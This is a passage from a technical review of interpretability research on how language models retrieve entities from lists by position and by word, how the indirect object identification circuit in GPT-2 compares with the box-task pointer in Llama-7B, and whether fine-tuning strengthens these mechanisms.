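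Their method compares two averages. For order, they take the query q at the final token and pair it with the key k of the right box, whose place in the list matches that of the object in the question. They also pair it with the keys of the other boxes, whose places don't match. Multiplying q by the transpose of k gives a matrix that records how each part of the query goes with each part of the key. The difference between the averages is

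ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

Anything that matching and non-matching pairs share cancels out. A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions in the query and in the key that carry the feature, and the number of large singular values shows how many directions the feature needs. The researchers first tested the method on small attention heads trained with known features. It found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the features apart.

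For the lexical feature, they copied each prompt and replaced the queried object in both the question and the list, so that "the jam is in box Z" became "the pen is in box Z". The matching key came from that object's box in the original prompt, and the non-matching key came from the box in the copy. Both boxes have the same place in the list, so the difference between the keys reflects the word. They used 3,000 prompts with nine object–box pairs each and studied nine heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to the right box at least 30% of the time.

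Order usually took up two or three directions and the lexical feature nine or ten. Lee and colleagues then swapped these components between the keys of the correct box and another box. Swapping either component moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random components of the same size did almost nothing. A single head can therefore match on order and words at the same time.

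The score is a dot product, so if the query is written as q_order + q_lex + q_rest, each part adds its own contribution to a token's score. In the example that Lee and colleagues show, a visible share of the scores comes from neither order nor the lexical feature. They didn't look for a reflexive component. Their prompts asked which box an object was in, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the lexical pointer strongest with that word order.

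The number of directions may help explain the blur. Nine positional addresses can't all be orthogonal in three dimensions, so a query for one place will partly match others. The nine or ten dimensions for word identity are enough to keep nine words separate. This would make the positional peak broad and the lexical peak sharp, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, measured the spacing between places using the residual stream at the final token. Zhou recorded how the stream changed when the question switched from one fact in a list to another, then averaged this change over many lists. In lists of up to eight facts, the points for successive places formed a chain, with later points closer together. Adding the average change to the stream in a new list moved the answer to the intended fact, and this worked better the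 farther that fact's point was from its nearest neighbour. Success was highest for the first fact, fell towards the middle and, in most lists, rose slightly at the end.

### Which prompts the positional account fits

An average success rate can hide a clear split between prompts where an account works and prompts where it fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such a split automatically and applied it to the positional account. They used Gemma 2 2B and lists of ten groups in which people fill containers with drinks. The model gets this task right more than 98% of the time.

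They took 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and tested them in pairs, copying the final token's activation from each prompt into the other. They linked two prompts if both transplants produced the item that position predicts. Only 24% of pairs were linked. Since a link requires both transplants to succeed, the success rate for single transplants could be considerably higher.

Next, they searched for large sets of prompts in which at least 98% of the pairs had links. The main set was mostly questions about the first, second, third and tenth groups, and the remaining prompts were mostly about groups four to nine. This split agrees with the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and nobody chose the boundary by eye, since the search didn't use the group numbers. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, because the study used the same kind of intervention and a model from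 the earlier work, and Atticus Geiger took part in both.

A set chosen because its transplants succeed will have a high success rate, so Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which unseen prompts belong in it. A rule based only on the group number selected prompts whose transplants succeeded 90% of the time. A classifier that used the model's activations, broken down into simpler features by a sparse autoencoder, reached 98%. So some prompts must fit the positional account better or worse than expected from their place in the list, but Li and colleagues don't say what sets them apart.

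### Was the positional account refuted?

Models don't retrieve entities from long lists by position alone, but position still matters even in the middle of the list, where the positional pointer narrows the choice to a neighbourhood. Without the positional term, the mixture formula's similarity to the model's behaviour falls from 0.95 to 0.67. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the lexical pointer had a stronger effect when it indicated a group close to the one indicated by position, so an imprecise positional pointer can still help the model find the right word.

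Zhou argues for a stronger role for position. In his account, the model uses the name in a question only to work out where the fact is in the list, then uses that position to find the fact. With four facts, adding the average change from other lists produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random changes of the same size almost never worked.

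These transplants have the same weakness as the early box experiments. The new lists contain new names and new foods, so a lexical or reflexive pointer from the old lists would have nothing to match. The transplants therefore show that a positional pointer can be enough, but not how much the model relies on it when words are available too. Zhou gets better evidence by comparing questions about lists that share the same names. In the layers he intervened on, the person named in the question explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in the stream than the place of the fact did. Zhou accepts that the model also uses lexical and reflexive retrieval on long lists.

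How much a model relies on position depends on its architecture as well as on the list. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test with 20 groups on 22 models and 29 task variants. Thirteen of the models, like all nine in the original study, use rotary encoding the same way in every layer, or nearly so. In each of the thirteen, position explained more answers than either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. Position accounted for between about 37% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 65% (Qwen2.5 72B) of the answers that the three mechanisms explained.

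The other nine models are hybrids whose layers differ in how they encode position. Some omit positional encoding from certain layers, and others, including Gemma 3, change its settings between layers. In every hybrid, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share, and in Gemma 4 2B position's share was only 22%. The original finding that position is the strongest single mechanism therefore doesn't hold for all current designs.

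The families differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that another group had trained identically except for attention and positional encoding. On the box task, the model with rotary encoding in every layer followed the positional pointer in 17.6% of cases. The share was 19.4% for the model in which half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and 10.0% for the one that also removed positional encoding from the other half. All three relied mainly on the lexical mechanism, which this version of the box task favours.

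A linear probe for an item's position in the list was 94.8% accurate in the first of these models and 82.7% accurate in the one with the least positional encoding. A probe for the object paired with each box stayed at about 99% in both. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that layers with access to the whole list have trouble numbering its groups without direct information about position, so the words are a more reliable guide than position.

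Relying on words makes a model less accurate when the words are similar. In one test, models had to pick one of four labels, each four words long, in a long text. When the labels had two words in common, the fully rotary model was right 84.6% of the time, and the model with the least positional encoding was right 57.4% of the time. When the task was to return several values rather than reject competing labels, the fully rotary model scored 35.0% and the other model scored 80.8%.

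## Is it the same signal as in indirect object identification?

Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, steer other heads away from a name that appears twice. They were studying indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". The signal from these heads takes almost the same route through the model as the positional pointer in Llama-7B, and it also carries a position. However, it marks a name to avoid, while the pointer in the box task marks an object to fetch.

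### Steering away from the repeated name

Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads, but the comparison needs only three steps:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the token right after it. Both kinds write information about the repetition.
2. At the final token, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* put about half of their attention on the second "John" and pick up that information.
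3. The *name mover heads*, which act at the final token in later layers, attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and copy the name into the prediction.

The researchers measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56. They then ran path patching using sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. They patched each earlier head's output from these sentences only into the name movers' queries. Patching each of four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads, significantly lowered the logit difference. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

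Path patching also showed that the S-inhibition heads depend most on their values, which come from the duplicate token and induction heads at the second "John". Their keys matter less, and patching their queries had no significant effect.

The S-inhibition heads carry both the position of the first "John" and the name "John" itself. Wang and colleagues transplanted the heads' output from sentences with a different position, a different name or both, and found that the logit difference was roughly

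2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Each variable is 1 if it matches the original sentence and −1 if it indicates "Mary" instead. The name variable can also be 0, for an unrelated name. Position has more than twice the effect of the name.

### Where the two circuits agree

The argument that the signal in indirect object identification is the same kind as the positional pointer is based on four similarities. Attention heads write both signals at the final token, using content they take from an earlier token through their values. Both signals change the queries of heads that copy a word, and both carry a position.

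| | Indirect object task, GPT-2 small | Box task, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | "John" | The box label "F" |
| Heads that link the second mention to the first | Duplicate token and induction heads | Position Detectors |
| Heads that bring the result to the final token | S-inhibition heads | Position Transmitters |
| Heads whose queries change | Name movers | Value Fetchers |
| Effect on attention | Less to the first "John" | More to "apple" |

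The two circuits come from different models, so one can compare the roles of the heads but not the heads themselves.

Heads write both signals at the final token, which is little evidence that they are the same signal. The name movers and Value Fetchers both act at that token, so anything that changes their queries has to be there.

The route through the values is more informative. The S-inhibition heads carry the position of the first "John" but attend little to that token. They get the position from the second "John", where other heads have already copied it by attending to the first. The Position Transmitters do the same when they attend to the "F" in the question instead of the one in the list.

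There is good evidence in both cases that the signals act through queries, though the GPT-2 evidence has a gap. Wang and colleagues patched only the name movers' queries, because they expected the keys at "Mary" to contain little information about the task. Their experiment shows that the queries matter but doesn't rule out that the keys matter too.

Whether the two signals carry the same kind of position is the hardest premise to test.

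### A place in a pair

In GPT-2, the duplicate token heads could copy the built-in position vector of the first "John". Wang and colleagues suspected this but didn't check. Llama-7B uses rotary encoding, so it has no such vector to copy. If the signal in GPT-2 were a copied position vector, it would identify a token, whereas the pointer in Llama-7B seems to identify an entity group.

Available tests suggest this difference matters less than it might seem. When Wang and colleagues transplanted the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences with a longer opening, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the token's absolute position in the text. They expected it to mostly encode the distance between the two mentions of "John".

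Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, propose instead that the signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". They used a sparse autoencoder to break the attention output of layer 5, which contains an induction head, into features. Three of these features respond to a repeated name that earlier stood next to "and", and removing any one of them noticeably lowered the logit difference.

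They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from sentences that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of deleting those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

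Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal isn't a general code such as "second name in the sentence", because the change to "alongside" should have left such a code intact. The 43% is hard to interpret, however. The names stayed the same in that test, so any information about the name itself was still correct and could account for part of the remaining effect. The rarer word might also have made it harder for the model to recognise the names as a pair, regardless of how it encodes position.

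In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how GPT-2 small encodes the two places. They split the output matrix of each S-inhibition head into 64 components that each write along a single direction. Usually only one or two of a head's components were strongly linked to the name mover they studied. They then replaced one head's entire output with a vector along the direction of one such component and varied the vector's size and sign. At one extreme, the vector steered the name mover away from the first name, and at the other, away from the second, regardless of which name was repeated.

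This vector came from the model's weights, not the sentence, so it contained neither name. Position alone can therefore control where the name mover attends. The effect on the answer was less complete, since swapping the signal along these directions between nearly identical sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference but produced the other name only 35% of the time.

### The circuit changes with the sentence

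Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with both name orders and 15 wordings. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence. For every token a head attends to, the method looks for a small set of earlier signals whose removal would push the attention below a threshold.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups by name order. In Pythia-160M, a small model with rotary encoding, they formed more groups, based on the wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for sentences in four languages grouped first by name order and then by language.

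The two groups in GPT-2 differ sharply at one name mover. In one example, "Jack and Kelly" go to the garden, Jack gives something away, and the answer is "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and one S-inhibition head writes the same feature at the final token. This match makes the name mover attend to "Kelly". When the answer is the first of the two names, the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

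In the "Kelly" example, the feature at the name works as an address and the feature at the final token as a pointer. The S-inhibition head selects the right name as well as suppressing the wrong one, which makes it look much more like a Position Transmitter. The example also suggests that the name movers' keys contain information about the task. But a language model wrote the labels, and Franco and colleagues describe them as suggestive. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that fitted them reliably better than it fitted random text.

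The two name orders may not involve different mechanisms. Franco and colleagues point out that the signals entering this name mover's query in the two groups have negative cosine similarity, so they point partly in opposite directions. *Talking Heads* offers a simpler explanation in its results. If one direction encodes "first" with one sign and "second" with the other, reversing the names will reverse the signal without changing the mechanism.

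In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders, although the heads they found largely matched those of Wang and colleagues.

Circuits can also look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare words also worked for common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The researchers didn't test indirect object identification, so their results are a reason for caution and not evidence against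 Franco and colleagues' interpretation.

### Excluding one name and selecting one object

With only two candidates, steering attention away from one has the same effect as steering it towards the other. Suppose a copying head gives both candidates a score of 0, and an inhibition signal lowers one score to −4. The exponentials are 0.018 and 1, so the other candidate gets 1/1.018, or 0.98 of the attention. Raising the other candidate's score to 4 instead gives the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

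With seven candidates, the two signals are no longer equivalent. Lowering one score to −4 leaves the other six candidates at 0, and each of those six gets 1/6.018, or about 0.17.

| Signal | Attention with two candidates | Attention with seven candidates |
|---|---|---|
| −4 on one candidate | 0.98 on the other | 0.17 on each of the other six |
| +4 on one candidate | 0.98 on that candidate | 0.90 on that candidate |
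| −4 on all candidates but one | 0.98 on the remaining one | 0.90 on the remaining one |

A signal that excludes one entry solves the indirect object task but is almost useless in the box task, where a head would have to suppress the other six objects at once to find the apple. In experiments with only two names, avoiding the first has the same result as choosing the second, so such experiments can't settle which of these the signal does.

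The repeated word also plays a different role. In the indirect object task, "John" is a candidate answer, and its repetition marks it as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues exploited this by adding a second mention of Mary, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead did not hurt the model's performance.

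In the box task, the repeated label marks the entry the model should use, but the label is never the answer. The model has to get from the label "F" to "apple", so the pointer must match something that ties the two together. The indirect object task doesn't require this binding, because the signal only has to pick out an occurrence of the repeated name.

This also explains why the name part of the signal works in GPT-2. The stream at the first "John" contains the word "John", so a query that carries the name can match it. A lexical pointer to "F" has nothing to match at the earlier token "apple".

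### A task that needs a positive signal

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared exclusion and selection within one model, GPT-2 Medium. They first confirmed that it has much the same indirect object circuit as GPT-2 small. They then studied the Colored Objects task. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is. A solved example with other objects comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour.

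Of the 32 heads that rank in the top 2% for either task, 25 (78%) are important in both. These shared heads include most of those that detect a repeated word and those that copy the answer. Between detection and copying, the indirect object task uses three inhibition heads and a *negative mover head*, which directly lowers the probability of the word it attends to. Colored Objects uses three *content gatherer heads* instead.

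The content gatherers act at the final token and attend mainly to the word "color" and the second "pencil", the one in the question. Their output enters the copying heads' queries and directs those heads to "blue". Merullo and colleagues took the name "content gatherer" from Lieberum and colleagues' 2023 study of multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a much larger DeepMind model, because they considered the heads' roles in the two models qualitatively similar.

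To test this role, they stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

This positive signal is closer to the pointer in the box task than the inhibition signal is. The colour comes before the object, just as "apple" comes before "F", so the stream at "blue" can't contain the word "pencil". The copying heads must distinguish "blue" from "black" and "yellow" in some other way, and a position would be enough. However, Merullo and colleagues didn't test what information the content gatherers carry. All their prompts have the same length, so the model could even use a token position.

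The 78% overlap is well above what they found for less similar tasks. Only 4 of the 18 components that GPT-2 Medium uses to compare years also belong to the Colored Objects circuit. But the overlap is smaller in larger models. Among the ten heads that most affect the output in each task, GPT-2 Large shares five and GPT-2 XL shares none, although many of those heads still copy words in both tasks. Two tasks can use different heads for the same job, and the same copying heads can receive a different signal, as the content gatherers show, so head overlap is a poor measure of whether two tasks use the same signal.

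### Repairing the circuit with inhibition

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts but did not help. They spread their attention over the right colour, the wrong colours and the answer to the solved example. Patching in their output from another prompt even improved the logit difference slightly.

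Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split all their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

Only part of this gain is relevant to the comparison with pointers. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but this head lowers the probability of the wrong colours directly, without going through another head's query. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The copying heads' attention to the wrong colours then fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right one rose by 2.7%. This is the expected effect if the inhibition heads suppress the wrong candidates, as they do in the indirect object task.

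The researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the experiment isn't evidence that GPT-2 Medium could identify them by itself. They speculate that the content gatherers finish too late for the inhibition heads to use their signal. The experiment does show that the copying heads respond to inhibition even in a task where they normally rely on selection. Both signals can enter the same queries, but that doesn't make them the same signal.

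### The inhibition heads on a longer list

In the Laundry List task from *Talking Heads*, each prompt names between 3 and 20 objects, then names all but one of them again in a different order. GPT-2 small has to supply the missing object. Its S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects and suppress them, so they work by excluding multiple candidates at once.

When the researchers varied the signal along one direction, they could move the name mover's attention only to the first or the last object. With three directions from two heads, they could also move it to the objects in between. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. Lee and colleagues later found that order takes up two or three directions in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model with rotary encoding.

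The regions shrank as the list grew and started to break up at around nine or ten objects. The positional pointers in larger models also become imprecise in the middle of long lists, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured this with a different task and method.

The researchers then set the signal to a point in the region that corresponds to the correct answer's position. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

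This is the best evidence that the inhibition signal and the positional pointer are related. The heads that steer GPT-2 small away from one of two names write into a space that can also indicate the fifth object in a list, whatever that object is. But the researchers used the correct answer's position to choose the point in this space for each prompt, and they doubt that the model can use the space well without help. The task also has no query that names one entry, such as "Box F contains the". The results show that these heads can carry a position that selects an entry, but not that GPT-2 would use them that way to look up what is in a box.

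## Does fine-tuning strengthen the pointer?

Prakash and colleagues traced the Llama-7B circuit to explain a side effect of fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, Llama-7B named the right object in the box task much more often. They concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced a mechanism the model already had. That conclusion combines three claims: the fine-tuned models use the same heads, those heads do the same job, and the pointer they pass along is stronger. The same heads could be doing the same job even if the pointer were no stronger.

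### The same heads, and more of them

The study compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained on user-shared conversations. Goat-7B was trained on computer-generated arithmetic problems using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so the model computes with W + BA. FLoat-7B was trained on the same arithmetic data without LoRA, so all its weights could change.

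The table gives accuracy on the box task, where guessing would score 0.14. The last three columns show the accuracy of one circuit running alone.

| Model | All heads | 72 heads found in Llama-7B | 175 heads found in Goat-7B | 175 heads found in FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
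| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Vicuna-7B is hardly better than the base model, so there is almost no gain to explain. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the original 72 heads score 0.73 and 0.72, while random circuits of the same size score 0.01, so the original circuit is clearly still present. But it reproduces only 7 and 6 points of the 16-point improvement, and some of that could come from the MLPs, which these tests left intact.

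Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch and found the same four groups of heads, acting at the same tokens and connected in the same way. But the groups were much larger. The numbers in brackets show how many heads also belong to the same group in Llama-7B.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Fetchers | 40 | 68 (27) | 68 (27) |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | 28 (6) | 29 (7) |
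| Position Detectors | 20 | 40 (16) | 40 (15) |
| Structure Readers | 5 | 39 (5) | 38 (5) |
| Total | 72 | 175 (54) | 175 (54) |

The researchers describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. Three quarters of the original entries reappear in the same group, including most of those with the largest effects.

The researchers also infer that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit, but their search method produced much of the difference in size. Before pruning, the search started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in the arithmetic models. For the Position Transmitters, the starting numbers were 10 and 30, so the search could not have found 28 of them in Llama-7B. The rise from 7 to 28 is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning added Transmitters.

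The first row of the accuracy table also counts against this inference, since the circuit found in Goat-7B is more accurate than the smaller one even in the untuned Llama-7B. At least some of the extra heads must have been useful before fine-tuning.

### The same job

Prakash and colleagues repeated the transplants in each fine-tuned model, using the heads that had carried an object or a position in Llama-7B. The Value Fetchers still transferred the object, and the Position Detectors and Transmitters still transferred the position. The Value Fetchers did so more reliably in all three fine-tuned models than in Llama-7B, improving by 20% in Goat-7B. The position heads also improved in FLoat-7B, but in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B they performed about the same as in Llama-7B.

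Goat-7B therefore answers many more questions correctly with no clear rise in the position score. This doesn't rule out a stronger pointer, because the transplant changed only the 5 Transmitters that had carried a position in Llama-7B. If other heads in Goat-7B also carry a position, they would still indicate the original group and compete with the transplanted pointer, so each head's signal could be stronger without raising the score. The rise in FLoat-7B doesn't establish a stronger pointer either, since Fetchers that respond better to an unchanged pointer would also raise the score.

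The researchers then trained new masks on the larger circuits. The position masks selected 15 of the 28 Transmitters in Goat-7B and 13 of the 29 in FLoat-7B, compared with 5 of 7 in the base model. The researchers conclude that the added heads perform exactly the same function as the old ones. The masks support this for about half of the Transmitters but don't show what the others carry.

Removing whole groups of heads gives further evidence that the arithmetic models still depend on a pointer. Without its Transmitters, Goat-7B scores 0.13 and FLoat-7B 0.15, which is about chance. Without their 68 Value Fetchers, the two models still score 0.41 and 0.51, so other heads must be able to take over much of the fetching. Llama-7B scores 0.23 without its Transmitters, but it loses only 7 heads, while the arithmetic models lose 28 or 29, so these scores can't show that fine-tuning made the Transmitters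 more important.

### Copying activations from one model to another

For the third claim, Prakash and colleagues introduced *cross-model activation patching*. An ordinary interchange intervention uses one model and two prompts. The cross-model version uses two models and one prompt:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and store the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, replacing the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones.
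3. Measure how often Llama-7B now names the right object.

If accuracy rises above 0.66, the copied outputs must contain more useful information than Llama-7B's own outputs. The method only works if Llama-7B can use the fine-tuned model's activations. The researchers found it interesting that it could, since fine-tuning might have moved the information into different directions or changed its scale.

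Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Copying the Position Transmitters' outputs produced a smaller but still substantial gain. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models transmit better positional information and fetch a better representation of the object.

The Fetcher result provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning changed the pointer, or even the Fetchers themselves. The Fetchers' output already contains the answer, so it includes the benefit of every earlier improvement. In the invented example with the ring, the lamp and the rope, a half-strength pointer gave "lamp" 0.79 of the attention and a full-strength one gave it 0.96. Suppose fine-tuning only doubled the pointer's strength. The Fetcher would then output more of the word "lamp" even though its own weights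 had not changed. Copying that output into the base model would carry over the whole gain and make it look as if the Fetcher had improved.

The Transmitter result is much more relevant. Here Llama-7B's own Fetchers, with their original weights, receive the copied signal and find the right object more often, so the signal must be better. The pointer might be stronger, or it might indicate the right group more often. Llama-7B gets a third of the prompts wrong, and in some of those its Transmitters may point to the wrong box. Multiplying Llama-7B's own Transmitter outputs by a constant could separate the two explanations, because it would help if the pointer were right but weak, but not if it were wrong. Prakash and colleagues don't report such a test.

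In the published head lists, five of the 28 Transmitters in Goat-7B, including L15H13 and L18H3, were Value Fetchers in the Llama-7B circuit. Both groups act at the final token, and a head that copies an object there can also affect the queries of later heads. If the researchers copied the outputs of these five, some of the gain might have come from the object itself rather than from a pointer to it. The lists don't show which of the 28 passed the position mask, so it's unclear whether this happened. FLoat-7B has only one such head among its 29 Transmitters, so its result is somewhat less open to this doubt.

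A more direct comparison would put the fine-tuned Fetchers' weights into Llama-7B without changing anything before them. This would show what the Fetchers themselves had learned. Doing the same with the Transmitters would show whether their own weights had improved or they were passing on a better signal from earlier layers.

### Less interference

Fine-tuning could also help by weakening other heads that interfere with the pointer. In the same invented example, suppose the query is (0, 8, 4, 0), where the 8 is the pointer to the second group and the 4 is a stray signal for the third. "Lamp" gets 0.87 of the attention. Removing the stray 4 raises this to 0.96, even though the pointer hasn't changed.

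The accuracy table contains some evidence for this explanation. Running the Goat-7B circuit alone in Llama-7B gives 0.77, so switching off the other heads recovers 11 of the 16 points without any training. In Goat-7B, the same heads score 0.81 alone and the full model scores 0.82, so switching off the others no longer helps. One would expect this if arithmetic training had mainly weakened the interfering heads that Prakash and colleagues suspect in the untuned model.

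The FLoat-7B circuit fits this explanation less well. It scores 0.69 in Llama-7B, which is hardly distinguishable from the full model's 0.66 in a test of 500 prompts. The same heads score 0.82 in FLoat-7B, so most of the improvement must have come from changes in those heads or in the MLPs.

These comparisons are rough, because the researchers chose each circuit for its performance in its own model. Still, the results from two models trained on the same data suggest different explanations, so a stronger pointer is only one of several plausible causes of the gain.

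### Arithmetic, code and a harder box task

The improvement depends on the version of the task. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested Llama-7B and FLoat-7B on the original box dataset, where the label comes before the object and up to twelve operations then add, remove or move objects. The prompt also includes two solved examples.

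| Boxes tested | Llama-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected by any operation | 97.93% | 89.33% |
| Affected by at least one operation | 4.34% | 5.85% |
| All | 28.67% | 27.55% |

The arithmetic model does worse than the base model in the first row, which is the closest to Prakash and colleagues' task. On boxes whose contents had changed, neither model beat a baseline that picked at random from the objects mentioned with that box.

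The two studies are compatible. When the label comes first, the model can match the repeated string and may not need a positional pointer. Arithmetic training may have improved only retrieval by position. Or the gain may be limited to one prompt format, in which case it is weaker evidence about entity tracking in general.

Other mathematical training produced no consistent benefit. Kim and colleagues compared models with versions that had received extra mathematical training and found marginal gains at best. Mistral did better than its mathematical version in most cases.

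Training on code had a clearer effect. Kim and Schuster had earlier proposed that it teaches models to track entities, because GPT-3.5 could do the task and GPT-3 apparently couldn't. To test this with open models, Kim and colleagues compared Llama 2, DeepSeek and Gemma with versions trained further on code. For DeepSeek and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the code-trained model was consistently better at tracking changes. The gains were minor for the smallest Llama 2 and for Gemma.

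These code models received far more training than fine-tuning usually involves. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion additional tokens and DeepSeek-Coder on 2 trillion, while one of the mathematical datasets was about a hundredth of the size of Code Llama's. The difference between code and mathematics may therefore be partly due to the amount of training data, as the researchers acknowledge.

The results are also purely behavioural. Keeping track of variables might give a model practice at binding, but this study didn't look inside the models to check. Tang and colleagues found heads that pass along positional information in CodeLlama-13B, one of the code-trained models, but this doesn't show that code training strengthened the mechanism.

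### Fine-tuning the inhibition signal

Work on indirect object identification gives better evidence that fine-tuning strengthens the signal. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences from this task, each ending with the right name. They then searched for the circuit again after different amounts of training.

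The logit difference between the right name and the repeated one rose from 3.55 to 11.56 after three passes through the data and to 26.83 after a hundred. Most of the increase came from the original heads. Heads outside the original circuit contributed 2.2 of the new circuit's 11.5 after three passes, and only 0.41 of 26.65 after a hundred. Some backup heads had also begun to act as ordinary name movers. Chhabra and colleagues call this pattern *amplification*.

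They also did a cross-model experiment that avoids part of the problem with the Value Fetchers. They copied only a head's attention pattern from the fine-tuned model into the original model, not its whole output. The head still used the original model's values, so any improvement had to come from where it attended. They report that every head in the original circuit performed better with the fine-tuned pattern, which would include the S-inhibition heads. If those heads attend better, they should give the name movers a clearer signal about which name to avoid.

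When the researchers copied a name mover's pattern, however, the improvement could have come from a stronger signal from the S-inhibition heads or from changes in the name mover's own query and key matrices, and the experiment can't separate the two. The researchers also found that removing groups of heads had a larger effect after fine-tuning. But the whole logit difference had more than tripled by then, so we would expect a larger absolute effect even if each group's relative importance had stayed the same.

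Fine-tuning on the box task corrected errors in Llama-7B. GPT-2 small, however, already preferred the right name more than 99% of the time, so training mostly made it more confident.

Models fine-tuned on other data changed less. The logit difference was 5.39 in a version trained to follow instructions, 4.5 in one trained on mathematical papers and 3.46 in one trained on Wikipedia text. A version trained on children's stories reached 13.51, but its training data included the full set of indirect object sentences.

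Chhabra and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can weaken the signal. They trained the model to complete each sentence with the repeated name, so that "John gave a drink to" ended with "John". After five passes, the logit difference had fallen to −11.06, and the name movers copied the repeated name. Removing the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. The model seems to have largely stopped using the signal, though training could instead have reversed its sign, since the signal can steer attention to either name.

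In another experiment, the training sentences ended with a random name that hadn't appeared before. The S-inhibition heads then suppressed both names instead of one. In both cases, retraining on the correct sentences restored the original mechanism and made it stronger than before. So how fine-tuning changes the mechanism depends on the training data.

### When the connections change

Both studies found that fine-tuning largely preserves the existing circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that this may be because the untuned models were already fairly good at the tasks. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem that the models did badly on at first, including sums, sequences and least common multiples. They tracked the circuits during fine-tuning, mainly with LoRA, in three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion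 parameters.

The components in the circuits stayed similar, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did on the three highlighted tasks. Change here is the number of components or connections that entered or left the circuit between successive checkpoints, divided by the number in the first circuit. Most of the new and deleted connections were in the middle layers.

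This matters because pointers travel along connections between heads. Two models can have the same Transmitters and Fetchers but differ in which Transmitter affects which Fetcher's query, and a count of shared heads wouldn't reveal that difference.

The difference between components and connections is less striking than it looks, because connections should change faster even during mild training. Wang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 5% of connections, so a small change in score could move one in or out, but a component should drop out only when it has lost all its connections. They also studied arithmetic, not retrieval from a list, so their results show that a head count can miss changes in connections, but not that fine-tuning rewires a positional pointer.

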